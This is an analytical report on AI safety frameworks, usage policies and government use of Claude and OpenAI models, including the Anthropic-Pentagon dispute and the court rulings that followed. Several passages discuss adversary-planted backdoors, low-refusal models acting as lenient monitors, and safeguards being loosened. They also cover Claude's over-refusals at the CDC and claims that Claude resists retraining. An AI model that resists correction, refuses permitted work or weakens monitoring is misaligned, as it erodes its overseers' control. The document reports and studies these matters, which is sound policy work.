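Anthropic based its judgment that the risk was very low on three things. The strongest was that it had found no consistent harmful goals in its models. It gave moderate weight to the expectation that governments would use AI more cautiously than Anthropic does, because they are usually slow to adopt new technology. It gave little weight to monitoring, because it sees much less of what happens on other organisations' systems than on its own. It also acknowledged that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder, so it was less confident of catching hidden behaviour planted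 in the model by an adversary.

The second of these was already doubtful when Anthropic published it. A month earlier, a memo from Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon, which was buying Claude Gov, to adopt new models quickly. Legislatures, which Anthropic had especially in mind, may still be cautious about AI.

Anthropic listed the circumstances that would call its own conclusions into doubt. One was credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed was letting any AI language model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Within weeks, reports appeared that the military had used Claude to identify targets in Iran. Whether that met the condition depends on how closely officers checked the model's suggestions, which is not public. The reported use seems close enough to the condition that Anthropic should have looked into it.

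Another circumstance was the deployment of a new model where one of the eight pathways clearly applied but fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see how the model behaved. Any new Claude Gov model could easily meet this condition if Anthropic still did not monitor its use, unless engineers with clearances were watching it some other way.

The chapter on automated research comes closer to addressing government conduct. In it, Anthropic worries that an authoritarian regime could take a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turn it into unexpected power to wage war or "surveil citizens". It adds that rapid research under human control could upset the balance of power within nations as well as between them. But the chapter covers state surveillance only when it results from a dramatic speed-up in research. In February, Anthropic rated the risk very low because Opus 4.6 could not yet automate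 such research. That reasoning does not apply to an agency that uses an existing model to search existing records.

Anthropic's August report raised the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents rather than to any government's actions. The main estimate covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The report kept the eight pathways, and the last one still treated major governments as possible victims of a model that undermines decisions within them.

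### What became of the ASL-2 condition

Anthropic's 2024 exception for intelligence agencies linked its usage policy to its safety framework in a way that its current documents do not. The exception loosened the usage policy only for models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the baseline protections Anthropic applies to models that do not yet need stronger ones. ASL-3 is a much stricter set for models that could give real help with, for example, biological weapons. The condition was a sensible precaution because it limited the looser rules to models that could not contribute much to a catastrophe.

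By February 2026, Anthropic's practice no longer matched the 2024 condition. Its most capable model with only ASL-2 protections was Claude Sonnet 4, but the main Claude Gov model was built on Sonnet 4.5, which requires ASL-3. The usage policy's current clause on government contracts doesn't mention safety levels. Anthropic may never have formally withdrawn the condition, since Claude Gov customers could have had separate contracts from the start. Either way, the safety framework no longer limits which models can come with looser usage rules.

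This makes practical sense because the old condition would have restricted intelligence agencies to Sonnet 4 and weaker models while any member of the public could pay for Opus 4.6, and a government would not have accepted that for long.

It is less clear what should have replaced the condition. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its framework to allow different ASL-3 safeguards for "sufficiently trusted users", provided it combined access controls and monitoring. It also described plans to vet these users for their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, to compensate for the adjusted safeguards.

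Claude Gov clearly had the access controls, because its users held clearances and worked on accredited networks. Anthropic did no monitoring, so the arrangement matched the 2024 description only if the government's monitoring of its own staff counted. This matters little for compliance now, because the February 2026 rewrite replaced the detailed lists of required controls and applied to every existing model. In the current framework, Anthropic still includes classifier exemptions for trusted users among the protections it promises to maintain.

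Such exemptions are reasonable when they are narrow. A biodefence scientist has to ask questions about pathogens that a classifier should block for almost everyone else. But a security clearance mainly shows that the government trusts someone with secrets, not that the person needs help with a virus or would use it safely. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A developer that exempts a few named researchers can ask what each of them is working on. If it exempts everyone on a classified network and doesn't monitor them, it is relying almost entirely on the clearance system.

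### One safeguard for two rules

An army officer might ask a model to rank buildings for an air strike, and a colleague might ask it to make a pathogen more contagious. Both requests break many developers' standard usage policies, and the second is also what safety frameworks exist to prevent. In a commercial model, a trained tendency to refuse requests that look harmful may stop both.

The developer might then sign a contract that allows targeting. It has to retrain the model to answer the officer, but would like the model to keep refusing the colleague. The Claude Gov audit suggests that this is hard to do precisely, because cooperation increased in some cases that Anthropic had not intended. Anthropic did not publish which cases these were, so the result does not show that Claude Gov became more helpful with pathogens. It does show that an exception to a usage policy can change the model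 in ways that are not written in the contract.

The February report also describes a more extreme version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic trained to refuse as little as possible and uses mainly for safety testing. It almost never declined a request, even when instructed to. When Anthropic had it grade the conduct of other models, it graded their cooperation with harmful requests much more leniently. Anthropic does not generally use such models as graders, but a military customer might if it wanted one AI system to monitor others and had only a low-refusal model available. Training the model to refuse less would then make monitoring both more necessary and less effective.

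Loosening refusals undermines a safety framework's capability tests less than its conclusions about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic already run these tests on versions that rarely refuse, so a government version with fewer refusals should have few unexpected capabilities. Anthropic lists Claude Gov's capabilities as presumably similar to those of the underlying models. But if a developer argued that a commercial model was safe to release partly because it reliably refuses certain requests, it needs a new argument for a version that doesn't.

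That argument could be sound. Classifiers are separate programs, so a developer can make the model more compliant and still have a classifier block anything about pathogens. For this to work, the developer would have to keep the classifier running on the customer's network, have the contractual right to let it block requests, and update it as people found ways around it. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on whether the contract gives the developer or the government the final say over refusals.

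### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 the news site The Intercept reported on a Pentagon document that seemed to settle that question in the government's favour. The document, released in response to a freedom of information lawsuit, was a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that expanded the agreement of summer 2025. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

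OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this. It told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The government's account changed several times.

| Speaker | Account of the document |
|---|---|
| Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon, at first | It was the signed and executed contract |
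| The same lawyer, hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI | Disregard the earlier answer; the Pentagon needed more time to investigate |
| Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant in the Pentagon's research office | It may have been a draft, but he was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it |
| The lawyer, days later | It was not the final version; the correct one would follow, with no definite date |
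| Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson | The phrase is not in any active Pentagon contract with OpenAI |

Tiedeman also promised a full explanation of the mistake and then stopped replying. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. It also obtained a separate page, signed by both sides on February 6, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of version P00003 that day.

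The signed page is the best evidence against OpenAI's account, but it isn't conclusive. The two sides could have removed the phrase without changing the version number, in which case OpenAI would have signed a P00003 that didn't contain it. Drafts are sometimes misfiled, and the lawyer's first answer may have been based on a quick check of the same mistaken file. The Pentagon could resolve this by releasing the correct document, but it had not done so at the time of The Intercept's report.

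OpenAI's explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but leaves open what OpenAI supplied. The February 27 amendment, which extended the deal to classified networks, has a section with the same heading about refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all of the section's text. A contract could also call for a model with far fewer refusals without using the word "minimal".

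Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase likely meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant only that the model should refuse fewer military requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so any version meant for that work would have to refuse less. But the draft did not distinguish refusals that obstruct lawful military work from refusals that protect against catastrophe, so if OpenAI had accepted the wording unchanged, the Pentagon could have complained about both.

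The episode also shows that Anthropic and OpenAI were closer on refusals than their public positions might suggest. Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to refuse less and had written about it openly. But the model kept at least some refusals, and Anthropic decided how much to reduce them.

### What the released contracts say about oversight

The other documents from the lawsuit contain little information about who checks how the military uses these models. OpenAI's "System Oversight" section is redacted, so it could give the company broad rights to inspect and suspend, or it could leave oversight to the Pentagon.

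The original July 2025 contracts contain more detail about cooperation. All four companies agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict dangers from the next generation of models so that the Pentagon could prepare for them. The Intercept also found that the companies would brief officials on how their models perform and join officials in simulated crises. Google was to hold seminars on responsible AI.

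This work resembles what a developer does under its safety framework. But a developer publishes a Risk Report to explain to the public how it judges its own models, while it gives the forecasts to a customer to explain what to expect from them, and that customer may be their only reader. Khlaaf objected that such forecasts tended to dwell on speculative risks that flatter the companies, and she saw a conflict of interest in having companies report on their own products.

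The contracts also allowed the companies to receive briefings on the Pentagon's missions and test data drawn from military uses. Anthropic lacked more or less this kind of information when it complained that limited visibility made realistic testing difficult. With a set of typical intelligence tasks, it could have checked how Claude Gov behaves in the work the model was built for. Yet Anthropic had signed one of these contracts seven months before it complained, so either the Pentagon had not shared much or what it shared did not help with this problem.

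### Do the rules for model behaviour apply?

Developers also publish documents that describe how a model should behave, whoever is using it. These could protect people from a government in a way that a usage policy can't, because a model trained to refuse a request does so immediately, even if nobody at the company knows what the customer is doing.

Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help any person or group gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline models, which are available to everybody, and noted that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Claude Gov seems to be a specialised model. So the only Anthropic text under which Claude should resist a government may not apply to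 the Claude that governments use.

The safety framework doesn't close this gap. Anthropic plans to search its records of AI development for training that is "out of line with the public Constitution". If the constitution does not cover Claude Gov, however, training that made Claude Gov too obedient would not count as out of line with it, so the search would not catch it.

Claude Gov probably keeps much of the ordinary Claude's character. The February audit found only slight declines on many measures of character, all within the range of earlier Claude models. The training was light and started from a commercial model that already refused many requests. But Anthropic has not published a test of whether Claude Gov would refuse the kind of request the constitution warns about, such as an order to identify the organisers of a lawful protest so that police can detain them.

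As written, OpenAI's Model Spec goes further. By the end of 2025 it contained a short list of principles that OpenAI said would guide its models' behaviour and its related policies across all deployments. One is that nobody should use the models for persecution or mass surveillance. Running a model on a military network is a deployment, so the principle should also cover the Pentagon's version. It has no exception for lawful surveillance, and in this respect it is stricter than the contract.

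The Model Spec states what OpenAI intends, and the Pentagon has not agreed to it. If a military model refused to build files on a city's residents because of a principle in the Model Spec, the dispute would resemble one over a request blocked by a classifier, except that OpenAI might have to retrain the model to satisfy the Pentagon.

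## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two usage restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed. The dispute is the clearest test so far of which rule binds when a government objects to a developer's terms. It is also unusually well documented, because Anthropic sued and the Pentagon had to file its emails and memos in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27, opens with a long account of mostly undisputed facts.

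### The original terms

By January 2026, the contractors that supplied Claude to the Pentagon worked under a much looser usage policy than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. From the start, it had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

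The bans had caused the Pentagon no apparent difficulty. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then awarded it the $200 million agreement of July 2025. The court found no sign that the Pentagon had identified any supply-chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

### From a request to an ultimatum

The Pentagon began pressing Anthropic in the fall of 2025, months before Hegseth's January memo made "any lawful use" the standard for every AI contract. During talks about whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform for generative AI, the Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans.

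From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded draft contract language by email. Lin described these talks as consistently respectful, but officials were less respectful when speaking to reporters. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official complained about a call from an Anthropic executive to Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude. The executive had asked whether Claude played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the official took the question as a hint of disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same incident and records that, before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei told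 it that Anthropic had no objection.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the government might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

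The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new language made "virtually no progress" because the apparent compromise came with legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will". Anthropic refused publicly on February 26.

### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two red lines with rather different arguments.

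His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, was mainly about reliability. He argued that today's AI systems make too many mistakes and cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment of a trained soldier. He did not call such weapons wrong in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defense, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. A sufficiently reliable model, with proper oversight, would therefore remove most of his objection.

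Amodei argued that surveillance law has not kept up with the technology. A capable model can assemble records the government already buys without a warrant into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. Better models make this problem worse, so only a change in the law could make the red line unnecessary. Anthropic also raised a reliability concern, telling the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

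Amodei conceded that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that it could choose another supplier, and he offered to keep Claude running during a handover. Anthropic was claiming a right to refuse a sale on certain terms, which is narrower than a right to approve operations.

### The Pentagon's reasons

On the day Anthropic refused, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. It wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", which he called "a simple, common-sense request" in a passage quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

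Even if the Pentagon wanted to do neither thing, it would not promise to refrain. Its leaders mainly argued that the decision was not Anthropic's to make. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later made the same point more calmly in a post quoted by MeriTalk, writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

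The Pentagon also objected on practical grounds. The official who spoke to Axios said that the two red lines had a considerable gray area around them, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block one. Michael told the court, for example, that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

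Michael's alarm is understandable, because an officer with hostile drones a minute away cannot wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the phone call Michael described was a way to relax that policy.

The government also cited Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The episode supports a complaint about refusals trained into a model, but it is weak evidence against the two contract terms, which could not block requests.

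Much of the disagreement may have been over the meaning of "mass surveillance", as Fortune suggested. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei's example was data that the government may legally buy. If the term covers only what courts already forbid, a contract for all lawful purposes excludes it and Anthropic's ban adds nothing. If it also covers profiles built from purchased records, the ban prohibits something that Pentagon lawyers think the military may do. Both men could sincerely oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about whether Claude should profile the owners of 50 million phones.

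### Which document each side invoked

Both sides argued about the usage policy and the contracts that put it into effect. The government usually called this the "terms of service".

| Speaker | When | Rule in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic spokesperson, to Axios | Before the ultimatum | "a specific set of Usage Policy questions" |
| Amodei | February 26 | Two uses "never been included in our contracts" |
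| President Trump | February 27 | "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" |
| Hegseth | February 27 | "The Terms of Service of Anthropic's defective altruism" |
| Michael, in the memo justifying the designation | March 2 | "terms of service that would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, a major rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The shared date does not show that either event caused the other. Amodei did not mention the framework in his statement two days later. Lin's account of the facts describes three layers of protection on the commercial Claude (training, real-time safeguards and the usage policy), and the framework is not among them.

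Anthropic would have had trouble using the framework even if it had wanted to. The framework has no threshold for surveillance, and its threshold for misaligned systems does not fit Amodei's worry about weapons, which was that models make mistakes. The Pentagon had never agreed to the framework, so citing it would have given Anthropic another reason to refuse but no further right to demand anything of the Pentagon.

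### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

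Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. One is section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 over concerns that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo of March 2. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and grew further when it sought a role in approving operations, used the talks for publicity and questioned how the military had used Claude. He feared that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. Yet on March 4 he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information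 officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The memo treated an open disagreement about contract terms as evidence that the supplier might secretly sabotage its own product. The main question in court became whether the law allows this.

### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Challenges to a designation under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed that challenge there. Its other claims went to Judge Lin in California.

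On March 26 Lin suspended the measures before her, but on April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the appeals court's reasoning that one company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

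The final rulings kept to that pattern.

| | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, by 2–1 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
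| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, it did not meet the definition | The Pentagon could reasonably conclude that it was |
| Free speech (First Amendment) | The government unlawfully retaliated | The court rejected the retaliation claim |
| Fair procedure (Fifth Amendment) | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond | The court found no breach of the Constitution |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on nearly all claims | Anthropic's petitions denied |

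Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read this definition as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and saw no connection to a company that openly argues about a contract. The court also found several procedural failures. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, though the law requires one. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, but the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

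The government's theory of sabotage also changed as the case went on. Michael first warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. The company answered that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic. In Lin's view, that distrust was based mainly on the company's public criticism, and the Constitution does not let the government punish a critic in this way.

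The D.C. Circuit gave the same worries much more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail.

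Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the argument in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Both rulings can stand because each court ruled on a different designation under a different law, and the government can obey both at once. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling blocks the ban across all agencies and the order against doing any business with Anthropic. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and wrote that it was free to choose its supplier and to end its contracts lawfully.

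The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because they disagreed about whether the same events showed that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind Lin, because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit. Only the Supreme Court could settle the disagreement for both circuits, unless one of the two appeals courts accepts the other side's view.

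The September ruling may also affect developers that are not in a dispute with the Pentagon. Every large model is hard to inspect, and any developer could in theory train a new version to refuse military work. Anthropic differed from other developers because it had insisted on limits and defended them in public. If a court accepts this as grounds for distrust, a developer that asks for limits risks losing more than the contract under negotiation.

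On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

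The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that a 2–1 decision from this court is not always final. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March order, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

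### The replacement of Claude

The Pentagon could stop using Claude without winning in court. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day the ultimatum expired, and by early May the Pentagon had announced agreements with seven more companies.

Moving the work took longer. In February the official who spoke to Axios had admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because its competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses. On September 10 Michael estimated that about 90% of the transition on classified systems was complete, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out on September 1, so the Pentagon was slightly behind schedule. But the work on Maven, the Palantir system that Michael singled out, had moved months earlier.

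Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, since he had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, but other companies' models had clearly become good enough for the Pentagon to do without Claude. Michael also thought that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind.

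Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, despite the break. She thought the government's interest in Mythos was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

### How much the restriction was worth

Anthropic never agreed to give up its red lines. The government had threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act but chose the designation instead. The usage restriction therefore gave the developer real power to refuse even the Pentagon.

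Anthropic's restriction applied only to Claude, so the company had no control over a task once the military moved it to another model, where the other supplier's terms applied. A lawsuit could at best clear Anthropic's name and protect its other business, but it could not restore the ban on mass surveillance to the Pentagon's contracts.

The refusal may have had some indirect effect, because it made military contract terms a public issue. Without the dispute, OpenAI would probably not have gone back to the Pentagon so quickly for its March amendment, which covers purchased data, one of Amodei's main examples.

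Refusing also put Anthropic's revenue at risk. The company told the court that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense-related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, and Lin answered that her March order had prevented much of the damage. Anthropic had enough money to wait for the courts to rule, which a smaller developer with one large government customer probably would not have.

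Anthropic was also in about as strong a bargaining position as any developer is likely to be. In February 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude for its classified work, and the official who threatened to drop it admitted that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic still could not keep two clauses restricting things the Pentagon said it did not want to do. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks and intends to keep it that way, so the next developer to object will be easier to replace.

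## The argument that frameworks stay intact while state misuse falls outside them

A developer's compliance with its safety framework can coexist with serious misuse of its models by a state. The case for this claim has four premises:

1. A developer can breach its safety framework only through the risks and deployments that the framework covers.
2. Surveillance, targeting and the use of conventional weapons by a state are not among those risks.
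3. Among the rules that developers publish, only usage policies restrict these uses.
4. A government can get a usage policy loosened without any change to the framework.

Therefore, a developer can comply fully with its framework while a state uses its models for these harms.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for this conclusion. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to rule out the reply that the gap is harmless because the usage policy would still forbid the harm. The conclusion is only about what can happen, so a developer that turns down a government does not refute it.

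### Duties beyond the listed risks

Premise 1 may be too narrow, because frameworks also contain general duties. Anthropic writes that it aims to make sure the benefits of its models exceed their costs from the perspective of the world at large. If an agency used Claude to watch an entire population, a critic could argue that the costs exceeded the benefits and that Anthropic had failed to meet its own standard.

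But this is a statement of purpose in the introduction. The corresponding duty is to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify "the identified risks", which Anthropic itself identifies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similarly loose provision, in which the company promises to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other areas and to update its approach "as appropriate". Google would break this promise if it never looked for new risks, but not if it briefly considered surveillance and decided against adding it.

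Anthropic also promises to keep its practices in line with the protections it describes in a Risk Report, or to track and report the changes. A government contract could lead Anthropic to break this promise, for example if Anthropic described a classifier against biological weapons, then switched it off for a military customer and never disclosed the change. But a contract that allows surveillance doesn't require Anthropic to change that classifier.

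Premise 1 therefore needs only a small correction. A developer can breach its framework by publishing a report late, whatever the risks are. But a state's use of a model puts the developer in breach only if it involves a risk or a protection that the framework covers.

### Categories that might stretch

Surveillance falls short of OpenAI's tests of severity mainly because it doesn't directly kill anyone, but targeting could meet them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives more than 50 deaths from a single incident as an example of severe harm, and one air strike can easily kill that many people. A model that chose the building to strike would arguably have made a material contribution to those deaths.

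The strike would still have to fit one of the document's four risk categories, which are loss of control, manipulation campaigns, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Only loss of control might fit. That category includes autonomous conduct that would constitute murder, assault, extortion or theft "if conducted by a human". This wording would seem to apply if an AI-directed drone killed a family that nobody had told it to attack.

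However, killing an enemy fighter in war is generally not murder, so the wording does not cover an autonomous weapon that works as intended and hits a lawful target. The wording also fits poorly when a commander orders an unlawful strike, because the model is then under control and the crime is the commander's. So premise 2 needs an exception for weapons that malfunction or act outside their orders.

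State hacking is a more important exception, and it is why premise 2 does not mention cyberattacks. If a government used a model to shut down another country's power grid, it would cause roughly the harm that OpenAI and Google describe in their cybersecurity thresholds. Those thresholds depend on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it, so the frameworks do cover some state misuse.

It is less clear whether a developer would treat a government customer as a threat. Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a deployed or stolen model. It mentions that well-resourced states might steal models with strong hacking abilities. A friendly military that buys the same model could also be a threat actor, but Google doesn't address this.

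Premise 2 could also become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. If the new version included a category for state misuse, the premise would be false for that company. Any developer could in principle add such a category to its safety framework.

### Safeguards as a third restraint

Premise 3 is false as worded, because it is true only of rules that bind customers. OpenAI's Model Spec includes the principle that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Both documents are public, and neither is a usage policy.

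A model that refuses a request may protect people better than a contract that forbids it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a February blog post supporting the company, claims that Claude resists retraining for evil uses. The author guesses that Anthropic could overcome this resistance, but only with a lot of work. If so, Claude's training would restrain a government, and the two sides couldn't remove that restraint just by signing a new agreement.

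The limited evidence on Claude Gov suggests otherwise, since light extra training reduced its refusals more widely than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic was not trying to make the model help with atrocities, so the model's refusals of the worst requests may be harder to remove. But counting on this without a test would be unwise.

Refusals also work badly when a harmful request looks innocent. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, calls technology a crude instrument for controlling moral behaviour, because built-in restrictions lack the context of real social activities. The group is concerned about restrictions that block legitimate work, but the same lack of context lets harmful work through. A model that would refuse to rank dissidents for arrest might still match their names with addresses.

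Finally, a government can bargain over safeguards as well as the usage policy. The Pentagon did this when it proposed a model with "minimal refusal rates", a phrase OpenAI says it rejected. Premise 3 should therefore cover usage policies and rules for model behaviour, and premise 4 should allow for negotiation over both. The argument still works with these changes, but it depends more on what developers will agree to.

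### The power to refuse

The obvious objection to premise 4 is that a government cannot loosen a usage policy without the developer's consent. Anthropic grants exceptions only at its discretion, and it never gave up the last two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed.

But the refusal covered only Claude. According to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, xAI had agreed to classified use without restrictions before Anthropic's deadline. The Pentagon also had models it could use without negotiating with a leading developer. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, point out that it had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. The parameters of these models are public, so an agency can run them on its own computers, and their licences often permit government use.

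Sanders and Schneier also think the best models have become close substitutes. They note that users prefer the top provider's best model to a lower-ranked competitor's only about six times out of ten. That figure may understate the difference for specialised military work, but the Pentagon still moved most of its classified work off Claude by September.

Anthropic's framework also did not require it to refuse. The company could have accepted "all lawful purposes" on February 26 without breaking any promise in the framework. A developer has the power to refuse, but the framework leaves open whether to use it.

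A stronger but less obvious objection to premise 4 is that Anthropic's framework relies on its usage policy in one area, biological and chemical weapons. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic writes that a strong safety argument will probably require restrictions on what the model does, quick action against "Usage Policy violations", or both. If a contract allowed an agency to design pathogens, requests to do so would no longer be violations, and Anthropic would have to base its argument on something else. Removing that ban for a government would therefore weaken the framework. Premise 4 still holds for surveillance and targeting because Anthropic's safety argument does not depend on the bans on those uses.

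### A gap or a defect?

The argument so far describes what some documents cover. Calling the gap a defect requires a further claim about what safety frameworks should do, for example that they should cover every grave harm a developer can foresee and help prevent.

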